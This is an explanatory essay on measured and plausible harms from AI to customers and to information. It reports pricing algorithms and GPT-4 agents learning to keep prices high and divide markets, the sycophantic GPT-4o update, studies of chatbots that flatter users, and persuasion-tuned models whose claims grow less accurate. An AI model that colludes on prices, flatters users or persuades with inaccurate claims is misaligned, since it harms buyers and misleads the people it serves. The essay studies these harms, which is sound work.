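AI can also cost people money as customers. Shops, airlines, petrol stations and landlords use software to set or recommend prices. If competing firms' programs keep prices above the competitive level, every buyer pays more. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. Some use the term whenever learning programs arrive at high prices that nobody designed them to reach. Others reserve it for high prices that firms maintain by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Buyers pay the same either way, but a court may treat the two cases differently.

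### How two programs can keep prices high

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each has a program that sets prices to maximise its own station's profit. At the competitive price, where neither station can gain by changing its price alone, each earns €10 an hour. If both charge more, each earns €18. One station could then undercut the other, take most of its customers and earn €25 for an hour. But if the other station cuts its price in return, and both earn only €12 an hour for the next five hours, the first station has gained €7 and lost €30 compared with leaving its price alone.

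The programs can discover this by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, here the prices that both stations charged in the last hour, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds a score, which estimates all the profit that will follow from that choice, with later profit counting for slightly less. At first the program picks prices at random. After each choice it updates one cell:

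new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ how much weight it gives to future profit. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, so that earning €18 an hour forever is worth €360, and that keeping the high price and undercutting both currently have a score of 360 in the table. Keeping the price gives 18 + 0.95 × 360 = 360, so its score doesn't change. Undercutting earns €25 but starts the price war, where the best score is about 333. That gives 25 + 0.95 × 333, or about 341, so the score for undercutting drops to 357, and further attempts move it towards 341. The program now keeps its price high except when it is experimenting.

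The programs can learn to retaliate in the same way. When the station opposite charges a low price, a station with a high price sells very little, so its program learns to give a low price the better score in that situation. As both programs experiment less, they can settle on high prices without exchanging any messages.

### What the simulations found

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether this would happen in a simulated market. Two Q-learning programs chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous period, which gave each a table of 3,375 cells. To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used a profit index:

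(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when the firms earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn what a single owner of both would. If the petrol stations would each earn €10 under competition and €20 under a single owner, and they actually earn €18, the index is (18 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.8. The index measures the share of the possible extra profit that the firms obtain, so it can be high even when the extra profit is small, as in a market where a monopolist could charge little more than competing firms do.

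The programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the score was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Giving the firms different costs or making demand unpredictable reduced the score only somewhat. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profit, as one would expect if high prices depended on the threat of retaliation.

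Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price from a typical 1.78 to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in over 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

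*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, October 2026), a replication, gives good reason to doubt that conclusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in nearly the same market, then switched learning off to test them. Prices were again high, at 0.67 on an index like the one above but based on prices instead of profits. The programs also responded to a forced price cut in the same way. But when they forced one program to *raise* its price, the other usually cut its own, just as it had after a forced cut. In nine pairs out of ten, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices. The price cuts that looked like punishment may therefore just be part of the programs' return to their usual prices.

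The threat was also weak. A single price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best possible sequence of prices against each partner would raise profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs that they trained more thoroughly, the gain was still 10.4%. The programs missed these profits because they stopped experimenting before they found the better strategies. For Q-learning programs of this kind, this explains high prices better than punishment does. The simulated customers pay too much under either explanation, so the dispute matters more for what regulators should do than for whether there is harm.

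### Would this happen outside a simulation?

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical case. If the two petrol stations changed their prices every hour, that would take 97 years. Prices start to rise well before then, but *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on letting programs set prices, treats Q-learning as too slow to learn live in a real market, so a firm would have to train its program beforehand.

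The program would then meet competitors it had never trained with, which creates another obstacle. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had found that such pairs could partly recover if they kept learning, but this took tens of thousands more periods. Coordination was also weaker when the programs could choose from 200 prices instead of 15, with an index of only 0.23. Real firms usually have far more than 15 prices available, so the early simulations probably exaggerate how much simple programs could raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews earlier work and similarly finds that Q-learning programs can keep prices up when they are alike and gradually stop experimenting, while other studies suggest that the result is fragile.

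Newer algorithms may overcome the problem of slow learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced algorithms in the same kind of market and found that some runs reached collusive prices much faster, with each program's strategy a best response to the other's. Although this happened only in some runs, slow learning alone is no longer a sufficient reason to think that algorithmic collusion is impractical.

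Language models challenge that case more seriously because they can set prices in a market without special training in it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two copies of GPT-4 a simulated market like Calvano and colleagues' and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer. After each of 300 periods, each model saw both firms' prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for the next period. Prices ended up above the competitive level.

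A small change in the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. One version repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. Another pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Across 21 runs of each, the first version produced clearly higher prices than the second, and profits close to those of a monopoly. Neither instruction would look suspicious to a manager, or to a regulator looking for an order to fix prices.

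The notes help explain why prices stayed high. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues reran the simulations from an earlier point, with a model's notes replaced by a sentence about avoiding price wars, the models set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such notes affect prices, though other considerations may too. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

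Language models can also divide a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models ran firms and chose how much of several goods to sell. The firms split up the goods instead of competing for all of them.

These experiments show that language models can coordinate without a long training period, but not how often they do so in real markets, where firms enter and leave, managers overrule the software and customers shop around. Some firms have started using such tools. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. They also cite research by Adams, Fang and colleagues, who found that AI's share of pricing jobs had grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups, the amount firms charge above cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But a firm can also raise its markup by predicting demand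 better, so this finding alone is not evidence of collusion.

### Petrol prices in Germany and Sweden

The strongest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing software in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that used it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available.

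Comparing stations with and without the software could still mislead. If a station's owner bought it because they expected a good year, the station's profit margin would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made at company headquarters to isolate the part of adoption that didn't depend on conditions at an individual station. They found that the software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. If better demand forecasting were the whole explanation, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

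Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In an earlier version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets rose 28% when both stations had adopted it and didn't change when only one had. A 28% rise in the margin is a much smaller rise in the price. If a station had been making eight cents a litre, it would now make just over ten, and a driver would pay about €1.12 more to fill a 50-litre tank. That is a small loss for each driver, but it can add up to a large sum across a country.

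The study doesn't show how the software held margins up. It may have learned to avoid price cuts, or the stations may have used fixed rules that had the same effect. The finding is therefore strong evidence of harm from pricing software in general and weaker evidence that AI learned to collude.

Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, found that the few Swedish stations using AI had slightly lower margins on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Most of their competitors presumably don't use AI, and the German results give no reason to expect higher margins in that situation. Swedish margins could still rise if AI became common, but so far there is no way to tell.

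Friberg also found that in markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. Faster responses can help customers by quickly spreading one station's discount to the other, but they can also discourage discounts. A station that would gain €7 in extra profit by being cheaper for a whole day gains only about 30 cents if its competitor matches the price within an hour, so it may see no reason to cut its price.

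ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* describes a 2026 lawsuit in which American drivers claim that California petrol stations let a common algorithm set their prices and gained access to confidential information through it. Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges* identifies the supplier as Kalibrate and reports an example from the company's marketing in which a station sold 2.2% less fuel but made $587 more profit a week. The example shows that higher prices can increase profit, but it doesn't establish that the stations colluded.

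### The RealPage case

Pricing software can also weaken competition without learning a punishment strategy, if competitors give the same program their private data. This is the main allegation against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), competing landlords sent the company daily data such as rents, occupancy and lease renewals, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them.

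A landlord with 20 empty flats might normally lower the rent because the building down the road could be about to do the same. If RealPage's software has data showing that the other building is nearly full, it can recommend waiting. The landlord earns more, but tenants lose the discount. The Justice Department also alleged that some features of the software limited rent decreases, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information. People chose this arrangement, and the software may have done just what its customers wanted.

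Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords and apartment operators in late 2022, and the federal government followed in August 2024. The main cases have largely ended in settlements:

- RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025, and the court has since entered the judgment. The company must stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and can train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor.
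- The landlord LivCor received a final consent judgment by July 2026, as Mealey's' *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports. Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes, agreed a proposed settlement with the federal government the same month.
- In the renters' own case, a Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

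In September 2026, the District of Columbia reached settlements totaling $9.3 million with two more landlords in the RealPage case, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

None of this proves that the software raised rents. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlement doesn't measure the damage either, because it also reflects the cost of a trial and each side's chance of losing. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that anticompetitive pricing cost tenants in buildings using such software about $70 a month on average, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The renters' settlement, which covers about seven years, is less than a tenth of that one-year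 figure. The estimate depends on an economic model of what rents would have been otherwise, so the true amount could be quite different.

Both measurements and simulations support the harm premise for prices, but the measurements cover only a few markets, and the software involved may use little AI. The German margin increase does not justify assuming the same increase in every industry that uses algorithms. The Swedish results show that the effect on customers can differ between markets.

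### Trading programs

The best-known case of automated trading going wrong predates modern AI. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%.

American regulators traced the worst of the fall to an interaction between programs. An investment fund had started selling about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value rises and falls with the share market. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This increased the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought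 only about 200 more than they sold. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading.

The fund's program followed a simple rule as instructed, so the crash is not evidence of present harm from AI. It does show that programs together can cause damage that none of their owners intended.

Regulators now worry about something similar with AI. If many firms use similar models and data, their programs may all buy the same assets in calm markets and sell them at the same moment in a crisis. Suppose ten funds each hold 5% of a company's shares. If one fund sells, the market may absorb it, but if all ten sell at once, half the company's shares are for sale and the price could collapse even though nothing has happened to the company. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions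 and so amplify shocks, but it was describing a possible future rather than measured harm.

Collusion is another concern. Gary Gensler, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, cited work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, who simulated traders using Q-learning. As Fish and colleagues report, the programs sustained profits above the competitive level. Collusion here means that traders with private information hold back instead of competing to use it, so prices reflect less of that information and other investors trade on worse terms. Dou and colleagues found that this could happen either through something like punishment or because the programs shared the same errors in learning. Similar explanations are at issue in the dispute over Calvano and colleagues' results. The evidence comes from a simulation rather than exchange records, and real traders' programs differ in design, data and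 speed.

Automated trading has also had measurable benefits. Someone who buys a share and immediately sells it again loses the spread, the gap between the price at which dealers sell and the price at which they buy. With a two-cent spread, this costs $2 on 100 shares. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange in 2003, when it introduced automatic price quotes for different shares at different times. They compared shares before and after the change and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies, and so improved liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price.

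That evidence is more than two decades old and mostly covers normal trading days, so it doesn't establish how today's AI systems will behave in a crisis. But a fair estimate of the harm from trading programs has to subtract these savings, and ordinary investors may well have benefited overall so far.

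## What has AI done to information so far?

A tenant who pays $70 too much in rent can find the loss on a bank statement, but there is no similar record of the harm when someone ends up angrier at their neighbours or wrongly certain of being right in a quarrel. Researchers therefore study harm to information mainly through surveys and experiments, which are good at detecting what people see and feel on a given day but much worse at detecting whether the effect lasts.

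AI could do this kind of harm by choosing what people read, flattering them in conversation, or helping campaigners and propagandists persuade and deceive them.

### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media feeds are usually too long to read in full, so a program decides which posts come first. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them in any of ten ways, such as retweeting, replying or lingering for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In simplified form, a ranking program of this kind works as follows:

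1. It collects posts that the user might see.
2. For each post, it uses past behaviour to estimate the chance of each type of engagement.
3. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It shows the posts in order of their scores.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply, whether friendly or furious, has a weight of 10. A cousin's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A post insulting the party the user votes for has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 and appears above the photo.

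Testing whether ranking makes feeds more hostile is hard because users also choose whom to follow. Someone who follows twenty angry commentators will see angry posts however the feed is ranked. Milli and colleagues therefore compared two feeds for each person. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

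Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than tweets in the chronological feed. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and people felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading them.

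For political tweets, engagement was a poor proxy for what Twitter users said they wanted. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, which supports the defence that the ranking gives people what they want. But when Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like those in each feed, participants rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, and rated the ranked political tweets lower.

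Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on those answers. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-based feed, mostly because fewer came from the other side and fewer insulted the reader's own side. Insults aimed at the other side were about as common in both feeds. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer to their opponents. A real platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so it might do better.

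Whether ranked feeds change people for long is less clear. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and colleagues, who changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts for up to three months and found no significant effect on users' hostility to the other side. Those experiments could have missed a slower effect. If writers have learned that insults attract replies, they will write more of them, and even people with a chronological feed will see more insults. An experiment can't measure this by changing the feeds of a few thousand users while everyone else's stay the same.

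The Twitter audit is good evidence that the company's ranking promoted anger and hostility beyond what users had chosen. But it covers only one platform in one month, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot writes its answers itself, so its developer can train it to write answers that people like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

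Suppose many users tell an AI model that they plan to quit their jobs and sell candles. Some get an answer that praises the plan, and 80% of them press the thumbs-up button. Others get an answer showing that they would have to sell 400 candles a week to pay the rent, and 60% of them press it. If the model were trained only on these ratings, it would praise such plans more often, even though the calculation is more useful. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

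On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its model GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

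OpenAI's tests had failed to catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from those the company wanted.

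Withdrawing the update did not end sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

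Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic answers affect people by having 800 participants discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one. After a single conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In related experiments with imaginary quarrels, telling participants that the advice came from an AI made no significant difference. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, participants also rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality.

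Sycophancy can mislead even a careful reasoner. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying more examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. A person who guesses "numbers rising by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel more confident because the new numbers fit. If 5 possible sequences fit the narrow rule and 50 fit the true one, a randomly drawn 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so the person could reasonably favour it. But if the chatbot picked the sequence because it fitted the person's guess, the sequence is no evidence for that guess.

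Only 5.9% of people using the chatbot with its ordinary settings found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence. Flattery in the usual sense can't be the whole explanation, because people did no worse when the chatbot was instructed to be enthusiastic and agreeable (11.8% found the rule). The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise. The task was an artificial puzzle that took most people about five minutes.

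A longer experiment found smaller effects. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 1,364 Americans discuss personal matters over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Satisfaction with real-world social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them. In a separate test, 54.6% of participants who had tried all three styles chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

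### Is flattering advice worse than no advice?

These experiments mostly compare a flattering chatbot with a more honest one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group with no chatbot and reached a more reassuring result. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot.

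The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up closer together than people who decided alone. For example, someone leaning towards giving the stranger $1 and someone leaning towards $5 might finish at $2 and $4. People also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A more sycophantic version reduced the convergence, but still did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed 249 researchers beforehand, and 82% expected AI advice to push people apart.

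Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn from the facts and counterarguments in the answers and discount the flattery they have come to expect. People who used AI less often, and who may be less aware of the flattery, converged less.

Both sets of results can be right, because flattering advice can be worse than honest advice and still be better than none. The results also concern different kinds of decisions. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only one person's version of events and few facts that could correct it. Its advice may do little harm to someone who would otherwise have brooded alone, but much more to someone who would have asked a blunt friend.

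The results also differ on whether people want more flattery. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic chatbot, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. People may like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy, so competition for users does not seem to be making the problem steadily worse.

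### The lawsuits over self-harm

The most serious allegations concern users who died. Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT led people to harm themselves or take their own lives. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen such suits in July. By 1 December, San Francisco had 33 coordinated cases, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026).

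One case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes how families suing the company are still finding out whether the law can hold it responsible.

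The number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often chatbots contribute to such deaths. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so many people in crisis will use it whether it helps them, harms them or makes no difference. One plausible way chatbots could contribute is by reinforcing false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports simulations in which users grow ever more certain of something false as a chatbot keeps agreeing with them. This happened much less often when the simulated users knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, but it still happened. Simulations can show that such a spiral is possible, but not how many people have gone through one.

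### How well AI persuades

Chatbots can also change people's minds when instructed to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

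Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word text by the same model. Giving the models personal information so they could tailor arguments to each person added less than one point, though many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. Telling the models to supply plenty of facts and evidence did more, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

Extra training for persuasion also worked on some models. In the most effective method, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. This method made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points.

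Accuracy fell in several other tests as persuasion rose. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a conversation combining the most persuasive settings would contain about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate. An average conversation had about six, 16% of them inaccurate. The person would therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

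In the study, a model instructed to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. The number of claims mattered more, and models that make a great many claims tend to get more of them wrong, so readers still end up misinformed.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, some of them world champions, who had chosen and researched the topics in advance and could win cash prizes. Its main advantage was speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. In another experiment, participants could give part of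 a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on a non-political topic, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

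### AI in elections

Experts warned that the 2024 American presidential election would be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Campaigns used far more AI in the 2026 midterms. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project considered its figure almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect.

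Some of the ads showed invented scenes, such as a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton and a Democratic candidate in front of cards celebrating terrorism. Most came from Republican campaigns, Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*. Spending measures how much campaigns use AI, not how many voters they fool. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral effect was yet to be seen.

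Foreign governments have used AI too. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a researcher who says legitimate outlets published some of this material. Its readers were not looking for propaganda, but it is unclear how many people read it or whether they believed it.

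Ahmed also describes tests of popular chatbots by the Brennan Center, a policy institute. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created it themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot to check a suspicious video may therefore get a wrong answer.

Fakes could also damage public trust even if they deceive nobody. In the Axios article *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt genuine material. A politician caught on tape taking a bribe could then dismiss the recording as AI. This harm remains a worry rather than a measured effect.

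### The sceptical case

These experiments do not establish that AI has changed many beliefs or votes. Most people will not discuss politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes unless they are in a paid study. Suppose a campaign persuaded 2% of voters to have such a conversation, and each of them was still 1.9 points more favourable months later. Average opinion across the electorate would have moved by 0.02 × 1.9, or about 0.04 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that how many people see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is.

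Sceptics also argue that demand for false content matters more than supply. Someone who wants a reason to distrust an election can already find more false stories written by people than they have time to read, so adding AI-written ones would not increase how many they can read. Research on YouTube lends this some support. As Milli and colleagues note, studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, rather than through YouTube's recommendations, as many people had suspected. Those studies concern extreme content in general, so they are only indirect evidence about fabricated stories.

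The argument from demand applies best to people who are already looking for such content, and less well to readers of a local newspaper that has unknowingly printed a story by an invented reporter. Limited reach may also become less of an obstacle as people use AI for other purposes. In a survey reported by Xinhua, about 40% of voters said they had received election information from an AI search summary. Errors in these summaries could reach far more people than a campaign's chatbot would, even if the summaries are not meant to persuade anyone.

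On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right about votes. A very small shift could still decide a close election, but so could other minor factors, such as rain on polling day.

### Which harms are established

Researchers have measured three harms fairly well. Twitter's ranking algorithm promoted angry and hostile posts, including political posts that users said they did not want. Sycophantic chatbot answers made people more confident that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it, at least right after the conversation. The methods that make chatbots more persuasive often make them less accurate.

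Several more serious harms are plausible but unmeasured. Sycophantic chatbots may have deepened some users' delusions or contributed to some deaths. People may have learned from ranked feeds to write more hostile posts, and fakes may be reducing trust in genuine recordings. Months of flattery could make human company less satisfying, but so far the only evidence is a small effect in one three-week experiment.

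The evidence does not support claims that AI-made content has swung a national election, that ranked feeds have made users lastingly more hostile to the other political side, or that chatbots generally push people towards extreme views. The best available experiments on feeds and chatbots found neither effect.

For information, the harm premise rests on small effects on a very large number of people. Being half a point less willing to apologise matters little in one quarrel but might matter across hundreds of millions of users, depending on how long the effect lasts and how often people ask for such advice. Neither is known well enough to estimate *D*, the yearly damage, in dollars. Anyone who needs a dollar figure to defend the argument will have to take it from work or prices, where losses are measured in money.

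## Are these harms failures of alignment or of coordination?

The cause premise is that much of the present damage comes from misalignment or failed coordination. Whether that is true depends on whose goals an AI system ought to serve. For example, a program that raises rents is misaligned if it ought to serve tenants as well as landlords, but not if it ought to serve only landlords.

### Whose goals count

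*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) introduces the distinction between direct and social alignment. Direct alignment can fail because the operator misjudges what they want, because they convey it badly to the system, or because the system carries it out badly. In one of the paper's examples, Ted has the reasonable goal of a hiring program free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The program still makes biased decisions because it finds names, addresses and schools that correlate with race.

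In another example, Mark builds a program that recommends posts on a social network so as to maximise engagement. He finds that it greatly increases political polarisation and leaves it running. Mark is getting what he wants, so this is a failure of social alignment. Korinek and Balwit later retell the story with Mark dismayed by the polarisation. In this version the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the program too narrow a goal. The two versions differ only in Mark's wishes, which an audit of the software wouldn't reveal. A direct failure can also become a social one over time, for example if the dismayed Mark does nothing for a year because engagement is profitable.

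Social alignment also raises the problem of working out what society wants. Suppose three friends vote on what a shared feed should show first. Ann's order is news, sport, music; Ben's is sport, music, news; and Cy's is music, news, sport. Two of the three prefer news to sport, two prefer sport to music, and two prefer music to news, so majority voting gives no consistent order. Korinek and Balwit therefore set a lower standard, under which a system violates social alignment only if its choices contradict rankings that people generally agree on. Most people agree that employers shouldn't discriminate by race, so Ted's program fails the test. They agree much less on how much political argument belongs in a feed, and some complaints about feeds are really political disagreements.

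### Four kinds of cause

The harms to workers, customers and readers fall into four groups, though most could arguably go in more than one.

| Cause | Examples | Why someone might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails its operator | The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users; a biased hiring tool whose developer wanted a fair one | Milder flattery may suit a company that wants users to come back |
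| The system serves its operator at others' expense | Twitter's ranking of hostile posts; invented scenes in campaign adverts | Twitter's users are also its customers, and the ranking showed them political posts they didn't want |
| Several systems interact badly | Higher margins where competing German petrol stations all used pricing software | The stations' owners gained |
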